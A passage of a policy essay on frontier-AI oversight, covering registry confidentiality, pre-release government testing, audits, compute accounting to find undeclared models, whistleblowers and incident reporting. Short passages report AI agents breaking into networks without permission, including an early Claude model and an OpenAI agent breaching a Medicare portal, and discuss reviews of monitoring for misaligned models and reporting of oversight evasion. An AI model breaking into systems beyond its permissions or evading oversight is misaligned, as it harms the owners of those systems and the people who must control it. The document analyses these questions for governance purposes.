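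The office can also store the restricted fields separately, under a number instead of the model's name. A thief would then have to break into two systems to learn that Heron is the model that broke into 14 of 20 networks. But in an emergency somebody has to match the two parts within minutes, and that person's account becomes the obvious target. A log of who opened each entry discourages curious staff and helps investigators after a leak. It does little against a hacker with a stolen password unless someone is watching the log at the time, and it can't stop an official from taking what he has read to a rival company.

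These measures reduce the damage from a break-in, but one could still happen, so officials should design the record on the assumption that a foreign government will eventually read it. The specimen record meets that standard reasonably well. Its theft would hurt Larkfield commercially and give attackers a head start, but they would still have to steal the model itself.

### The registry as a weapon against companies

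A government could also abuse the registry itself by delaying a disfavored company's registration, demanding more detail from that company than from its rivals, or leaking an embarrassing test result. If the law forbids customers to use unregistered models, as both proposals would, an official can close a business by withholding a registration number, but he can do much less if the registry is only a list.

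China shows that the worry is realistic. Its rules require providers of generative AI to respect "core socialist values", and Convergence Analysis describes the registry as mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's agenda. Officials can also write general rules with one company in mind. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China added algorithms to its export list in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company. ChinaTalk traces the new trigger for foreign ownership to Meta's December 2025 deal to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. The deal was reversed after Chinese officials reviewed it.

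A democracy can build in protections that China's system lacks. The law can make registration automatic once the form is complete, so that nobody has discretion to refuse it. It can require the same information from every developer, and make officials who want more give written reasons that a court may review. A separate law with its own tests can govern the power to suspend a model, which keeps running the registry separate from punishing companies.

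But confidentiality makes abuse harder to spot. McKernon and colleagues count lower public scrutiny as a practical advantage of a private registry because it would make the registry quicker to set up. It would also make it easier for officials to pressure one company unnoticed, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not complain. The access log is useful if people outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, can read it and ask why an official repeatedly opened one company's entry. Their oversight could not stop a government willing to change the law, but it could force the government to act publicly.

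## Giving government testers access before release

An official who opens the specimen record for Heron, the invented model, reads that Heron broke into 14 of 20 practice networks and that nobody has tested it on biology. She has only the developer's word for the break-ins, and she can't tell what Heron knows about biology. Testers who can run the model themselves can repeat the break-ins, try harder networks and do the missing biology tests.

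### What testers add and what they need

A test score depends on how the testers run the model. If Heron's developer allowed the model one attempt per network, government testers who allow ten might see it break into 18. The developer would have reported its figure honestly, but the higher one is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do. Outside tests can also support a company's claims. Some people dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as publicity (Ball and Frazier, 2026, *Kicking the Tires*). Britain's AI Security Institute then found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

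Governments also have knowledge and resources that companies lack. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation lists classified intelligence, expertise in defense against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. A company's staff can check whether a model explains textbook virology, but they don't know the steps that weapons programs keep secret, so they can't check whether the model has worked one out.

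Testers need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Testers also need the ordinary version, to see how easily a user can get past the refusals. Developers frequently give models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center.

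Testers also need a log of every step an agent takes. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who look only at the finished booking may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

Testers can run the model on the developer's servers, but the company could then see their questions, which is a problem if the questions are classified. Running it on government servers avoids this but requires officials to protect the weights from theft. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

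Ball and Frazier think developers might agree to two or three weeks of testing before a general release. Longer tests would add to the testers' workload as well as delay releases. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had once released six models within three months (reported in Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). At that rate, testers would be working on an average of two models at any time if each test took 30 days, and six if each took 90 days.

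Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens after a bad test result. For hacking risks, Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI pass its findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director would judge whether a significant incident was about to happen. If so, CISA could use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies find and fix weaknesses in their networks. The release would still go ahead, but hospitals and election offices would be better prepared.

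That works for software flaws because people can patch software, but no similar fix can protect the public from a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. In that case, the model needs stronger safeguards, fewer users or a delayed release, and officials need either the company's consent or a legal power to make those changes.

### The agreements with American developers

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to match its priorities. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American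 frontier developers, though Meta was not among them.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total also includes assessments made after release, and NIST did not say how many of each there were. Still, the count is good evidence that companies will give the government access to unreleased models and that the government can test them.

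The center is fragile and has no permanent basis in law. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the center still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

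The center's budget is $10 million a year. If developers kept releasing 24 models a year, the rate Chilson described, the center could spend at most about $417,000 on each one. The actual amount would be lower because the center also does much other work, including assessing Chinese models and writing security guidelines.

In the fall of 2026, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. An earlier executive order had assigned the classified work elsewhere.

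### From a 90-day window to 30 days

In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have let developers give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. Some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to KRDO. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and slow American companies down.

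Trump signed a revised order on June 2. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured the shorter window of 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and another official had also pushed for the sentence that rules out mandatory licensing, but that sentence was already in the leaked May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full. The two versions' testing provisions are nearly identical apart from the number of days.

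The signed text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can do the following:

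- ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The government's 30 days count back from the date trusted partners get the model, although many news reports describe them as counting back from public release. If partners got the model in the earlier example on day 206, two weeks before the public, the government's access could begin on day 176, after 46 days of internal use. The 30 days are also a maximum, because the order's wording is "up to", so a developer that gave the government its model only one day before its partners would still comply.

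Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered, because the criteria are secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria also don't go through the public comment process that federal standards usually do. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, before the agencies had finished the framework, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

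OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one at a time, according to Quartz (2026). The company launched the model broadly on July 9, according to Automated Home, so the delay lasted about two weeks.

It is unclear how voluntary this was. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limited launch as a response to a request. But the government had already ordered Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. Under the June order, the testing provisions can't be read as authority for a licensing scheme, but the order doesn't stop a cabinet secretary from informally pressing a company to wait for approval.

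*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. Reuters reported that the company saw the limited release as a temporary step while it worked with Washington on a broader framework. At that point, no framework set out what officials would test in those two weeks or what result would let the launch go ahead.

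### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework said, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials then invited leading developers to a briefing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way. It added that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework.

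In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, but it appears not to have done so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers, who publish their models' weights, had mostly missed the preview. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed three open questions: how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The public still has no official answer to the first two.

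Companies have used the process. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Outsiders therefore can't count the models that were reviewed or name any that weren't.

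Since then the administration has put more weight on companies checking themselves. In late September six of them signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. None of the commitments reported from that meeting gives government testers access to a model.

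The next change may come from the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has until February 1, 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Officials would receive those reports after harm had occurred, whereas testing is meant to find dangers beforehand.

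### Britain's access

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American center's. Its test of Mythos shows what it can do with a model, yet Anthropic left it out of early access to Mythos 5.1.

The institute's access depends on the developer's consent, which its skill and money evidently don't guarantee. The US government has other ways to press an American company, as OpenAI found in June. Britain has fewer, since most of the leading companies have their headquarters elsewhere. The June order may also make access harder for allies. If American officials help choose which organizations get a model early, a foreign testing institute may need the US government's approval as well as the company's. A treaty or a standing agreement between the two governments could settle this in advance.

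### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the clearest alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Besides hacking, the tests would cover loss of control and help with weapons.

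Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had their own bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, by the week of the June order. Pressure for compulsory testing also came from Trump's own side in May, when Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to require it for advanced models.

California may act before Congress does. The governor's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that companies undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state. The state has also recently passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Private testers would do much of the work under state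 supervision. This would ease the shortage of government staff, but private testers may have no access to classified information about weapons.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Commerce Department center, with other agencies | Before or after release | Yes |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Yes |
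| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Whenever the developer agrees | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Before deployment | No |
| California panel's proposal | Independent organizations | Training, development and deployment | No |

Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could compel such testing under existing law, so a federal mandate would probably need Congress. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

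### Voluntary or compulsory

Government testers lose voluntary access when a company declines, as happened to Britain's institute with Mythos 5.1. Ball and Frazier reply that companies have good reasons to accept, because a developer that skipped federal testing and then saw its model used in a wave of attacks would face terrible publicity and perhaps the mandatory regime it had hoped to avoid. Their argument has held so far for the largest American companies, five of which had signed agreements by May.

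But the threat of bad press works only if journalists can find out which companies declined testing, and the framework lets everyone keep that secret. Publishing the name of each released model and whether the government had tested it would fix this at almost no cost, without revealing any test results. It would not influence a company that has no public reputation to protect or one that does not release its model.

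The cyber benchmark doesn't measure other dangerous abilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not be a covered frontier model under the June order. CAISI's agreements partly make up for this, because the center also tests for biological and chemical risks. But CAISI has a small fraction of the NSA's resources, and its stated priorities don't mention models that speed up AI research or escape their developer's control.

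Critics of compulsory review worry most about delay. A defender who waits a month for a better model spends that month with worse tools, and a Chinese rival may not wait at all. Supporters can answer that trusted partners would get the model early, but a small hospital that isn't one of those partners would still have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a developer that takes part in voluntary testing releases its model later than one that doesn't, but they think the added security is worth the delay. This difference in timing is also an argument for a mandate, since a rule that applied to every American developer would not put careful ones at a disadvantage to the others, although it would not resolve the concern about China.

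Much of the delay is avoidable. In the running example, 90 days pass between first internal use and public release. Testers who got the model at first internal use, on day 130, could spend a month on it and finish 60 days before launch, while the developer was still doing its own tests. Delay becomes a serious problem mainly when the government learns of a model late, which an early notice to a registry prevents. But developers keep changing a model until launch, so testers would need a few days at the end to check the final version.

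Compulsory review could also favor large firms, which have lawyers, security staff and contacts in Washington. The voluntary framework already favors them, since the big companies got the briefing. Ropes & Gray warns that early access for trusted partners may also create tiers among customers. A statute would at least be public, and a high compute threshold would exempt most startups. The burden would be greatest for a small company with one very large model, and the government could reduce it by paying for the tests.

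Political pressure is a harder concern to dismiss, since the power to delay a launch gives officials more influence over a company than a registry does. The White House's reported reason for removing Burns suggests that politics can influence the testing body itself. But the GPT-5.6 episode happened without any law making access mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Ball, who describes the alternative to settled rules as "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access through back channels on terms that change from case to case. A law with published criteria, a fixed deadline and a right to go to court would constrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

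Access and approval are separate, though both sides often treat them as one thing. A legislature could require developers to let testers examine a frontier model within a set period, and allow the release to go ahead when the period ends, whatever the testers concluded. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to use a separate legal power and show their evidence. This would remove the main weakness of voluntary testing without giving anyone a veto by default. But the government could be blamed if it found a danger and had no power to act, which is a reason to establish that power first.

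### Models that are never released

CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, but only because the companies offered them. The June order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but the 30-day window depends on a planned handover to trusted partners. If a company keeps a model for its own research, there is no handover date, so the window never begins.

A compulsory scheme can have the same gap if it bans only the deployment of untested models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does better because it also requires developers to take part in the program, which could give testers access to a model before anyone decides to release it. California's proposal goes furthest because it would require testing during training and development.

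For such models, it makes more sense to start testing at first internal use than at release. The developer would already be notifying the registry then, and could offer testers access to the same version. One test would not be enough for a model that staff used for a year, because further training and new tools can change what it can do. Testers could return after a major update, or when the developer gave the model much wider access to the company's systems.

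## Checking declarations and finding models that were not declared

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, has trained a second large model and told nobody. Its record for Heron could be accurate in every field, and an official could read it all without suspecting that the second model existed. She would need evidence from outside the record to find it.

### How a developer can keep a model off the record

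Larkfield could fail to register the second model, or register it months late. It could split the training so that no single part crosses the threshold. It could also file a record that is true but nearly empty, with "not tested" in most of the fields.

| What the developer does | Evidence that could expose it | Weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never registers | Chip or electricity use that no declared model explains; an employee's tip; an incident involving an unknown model | Small training runs disappear among ordinary work |
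| Registers late | Start dates in job logs and cloud invoices | The developer holds most of the logs |
| Splits a run | Training logs; transfers of weights between sites or companies | Each cloud provider sees only its own part |
| Files an empty record | Findings of testers or auditors who had access to the model | They need the developer's consent or a legal power |

Splitting a training run leaves a trace in the training logs. During training, developers track the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss starts at about ln(100,000), or 11.5. If the log of a supposedly new run starts at 2, the developer began with an already trained model. An auditor could see this in the first few lines of the log, provided the developer hands over the real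 one.

### Comparing a declaration with the chips

An official can also apply the hardware-based estimate of compute to a whole site, to find the largest training run it could have supported:

possible FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose Larkfield's site has 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and they run at 40% utilization for the 120 days of Heron's training. That is 1.04 × 10^7 seconds, so the site could have performed:

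6 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.04 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Larkfield declared 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for Heron, a little less than half of the estimated total. The remaining 1.3 × 10^26 would be enough for another model of the same size. But utilization is uncertain. At 30%, the total falls to 1.9 × 10^26, which leaves too little for a second model above California's threshold. At 50%, it rises to 3.1 × 10^26.

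Because of the gap, the official can ask Larkfield to account for the rest of its chip time with job logs. The gap doesn't prove that Larkfield hid anything, since the other chips may have served customers, run small experiments or stood idle during repairs.

If she doesn't know the number of chips, she can estimate it from the electricity supply. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 60,000 of them need about 84 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and training with less precise arithmetic can double a chip's speed, so she also needs to know which chips the site has and how the developer uses them.

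Chip accounting can reveal a second model the size of Heron, but it can't enforce the lower thresholds. Larkfield's site would need 48 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than five to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. A hidden run at the EU threshold would use only 4% of the site's capacity over the 120 days, far less than the uncertainty about utilization. The site could train the small distilled model from the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, in 14 hours.

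### Cloud providers, chip sellers and power companies

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider, which bills by the hour and knows when each job began. The provider can notice tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks without reading the customer's data. At 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. A law could require providers to report any customer whose use passes a limit, which would have to be well below 70 million H100-hours because a customer could divide the work among several providers. The registry office would then have to add up each customer's total across providers.

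In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on AI behind it a year later. That order had also required owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and computing power. Larkfield's site, at 6 × 10^19, would have fallen below that threshold even though it could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks.

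Cloud reports also omit companies that own their data centers, as several of the largest developers do. Chip sellers know how many chips they shipped and to whom, but the first buyer may resell them. Power companies can measure a site's load but don't know what the computers are doing, and a site may generate some of its own electricity. An office that combined these records would have a reasonable estimate of which companies could train a frontier model, but it would still need access to their logs to learn which ones had done so.

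### Audits and California's two new laws

Accountants distinguish between checking that everything on a list exists and checking that the list is complete. An auditor who starts from Larkfield's registry entries will find only Heron. To find the undeclared second model, she has to start from the computers, identify the year's largest jobs, and check which declared model, if any, each one belonged to.

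California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One, whose final text is on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing the risks of AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for them covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its work or lets its cybersecurity lapse. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

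The other law, summarized on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of a company's controls for complying with state AI law. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have a financial interest that could affect their judgment. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

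California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved up the deadline for the verification criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and set a deadline of December 1, 2027, for the auditor register, which the law hadn't required until 2029.

Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, so a developer that wants to hide a model can choose not to. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the bill's framework voluntary. Verification organizations send the state yearly reports, but these cover the organizations' own methods and funding, so officials won't learn which models a company has from them.

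California has considered compulsory audits several times. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit of each large developer, and no AI bill with such a requirement had become law in the state. Industry groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no common standards. The new laws should weaken that objection by 2028, when Illinois's compulsory annual audits begin. Illinois auditors will receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit and must report material deviations from the law. The federal discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would go further by requiring audits twice a year by licensed organizations that see unredacted records.

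An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract may hesitate to ask about unexplained computing jobs. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. In November, the governor's expert panel proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment by the state would remove much of this pressure, but someone would still have to pay for the audits. The panel's proposed surcharge on audit fees wouldn't cover them, because the money would go to a public computing project.

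### What a company's own account can leave out

Anthropic publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them, so the public version can be compared with what the reviewers saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

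A regulator with only the public report would therefore have overrated the safeguards, even if every sentence in it was true. The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither. Reviewers in this position can find information the company removed before publication, but not information it never wrote down.

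METR had wider access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. It helps the public to know that findings were redacted, but an official would need to see them.

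A report can also be complete for the models it covers but omit an important one. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out, so it didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using that month. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), by contrast, has a section on unreleased models and covers an internal-only "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders thus learned that the model existed, but they can't tell from the label which later product, if any, it became.

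The company may not know about the problem either. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. An internal setting had disabled both the filters and the logging, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The platforms had about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. Anthropic found no clear malicious use when it later reviewed the raw transcripts. In its February report, published while the filters were still off, Anthropic had not treated the platforms as a source of risk.

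All of this evidence concerns one company, which discloses more than the law requires. It shows that honest reports can have serious gaps, but not how common such gaps are at other companies. Broader reviews are possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that reviewing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than reviewing one model when it goes on sale. That is also better for a registry, because a reviewer who looks at the whole company might find an undeclared model.

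Filing an empty record would be riskier if the developer also had to submit a short statement, signed by a named executive, that it has no other model above the threshold. An omission that SB 53 now allows would then be a lie, and an investigator would know whom to question.

### Employees who know more than the record

Dozens of people may know about a secret training run, including the engineers who keep the chips running. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Governor of California, 2025), but its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A cluster engineer who reports an undeclared run might not qualify, although she is better placed to notice it than most safety staff. The governor's panel wants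 to add contractors and former employees. A registry would benefit more from protection for anyone who reports a missing or false entry, whatever their job.

People inside the companies do speak out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticized the industry's safety culture, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers disputed this and accused it of putting its interests ahead of safety. Whoever is right, the firings may make their colleagues less willing to contact a regulator.

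Financial rewards could offset some of that risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of penalties above $1 million. At the same rates, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield at most $300,000, which is little compensation for someone who may lose a career and valuable shares. Adequate rewards would require larger fines or a separate fund.

Tips arrive unpredictably, and a disgruntled employee may be wrong. An official can compare a tip with the chip estimate and the job logs before accusing anyone. A tip that names a cluster and a start date is far more useful than a general complaint, because an auditor then knows where to look.

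### How quickly developers must report incidents

Governments can also learn of an undeclared model when a victim or the developer reports an incident. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents; states have acted before the federal government.

| Rule | Status | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
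|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California panel's proposal | Recommended in November 2026 | 48 hours | Not specified in CalMatters' account |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, June 2026 | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes the event occurred | Faster, on a schedule the Commerce Secretary sets |

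SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue test. The public can also file reports, so a hospital that finds an AI agent in its network doesn't have to wait for the developer. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to name the model, so an official could learn that an unreleased model had caused an incident and still not know which registry entry to open, or whether the model had one.

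SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if the model subverts its developer's controls outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody, the break-in may therefore not count as an incident. In his September order, Newsom asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent loss-of-control incidents.

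The federal bill is much broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report attempts to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and near misses, where only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm. Developers would also have to report certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or significantly automating AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong. None of these requirements depends on a model's release, so the bill would work as a form of pre-release disclosure. The Commerce Department would first have to write the thresholds that determine which models the bill covers.

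To encourage frankness, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use a report to prevent harm, to enforce the reporting duty, or as background in a case built on independent evidence. If Larkfield reported an incident involving its secret model, a state registry apparently couldn't fine it based on that report. This is probably a worthwhile tradeoff, because the office would at least learn that the model existed. A legislature that adopted both a registry and this bill should say explicitly that officials may use an incident report to add a missing model to the list.

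Shorter deadlines help only after somebody has noticed the incident. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company described a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that also involved internet access. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have saved at most 13 days out of more than six months. (The Australian government likewise learned only in September of an OpenAI agent's June breach of a Medicare portal.)

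Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Searches this large are evidently feasible. A rule could require developers to keep their agents' logs and search them every month, so that the reporting deadline starts sooner. It could also require them to report any period when logging was off.

### What happened with older registries

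Clinical trials offer the best measured comparison, because researchers can count the missing filings. Medical researchers had long been able to register trials voluntarily, but many didn't. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse papers on unregistered trials. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose by 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The journals had no legal power over researchers, but researchers needed them to publish their work.

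Getting sponsors to complete their entries proved harder. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to post results, usually within a year of the trial's completion, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. Companies reported more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials reported more often than those with few. The government had not yet fined any sponsor for failing to report.

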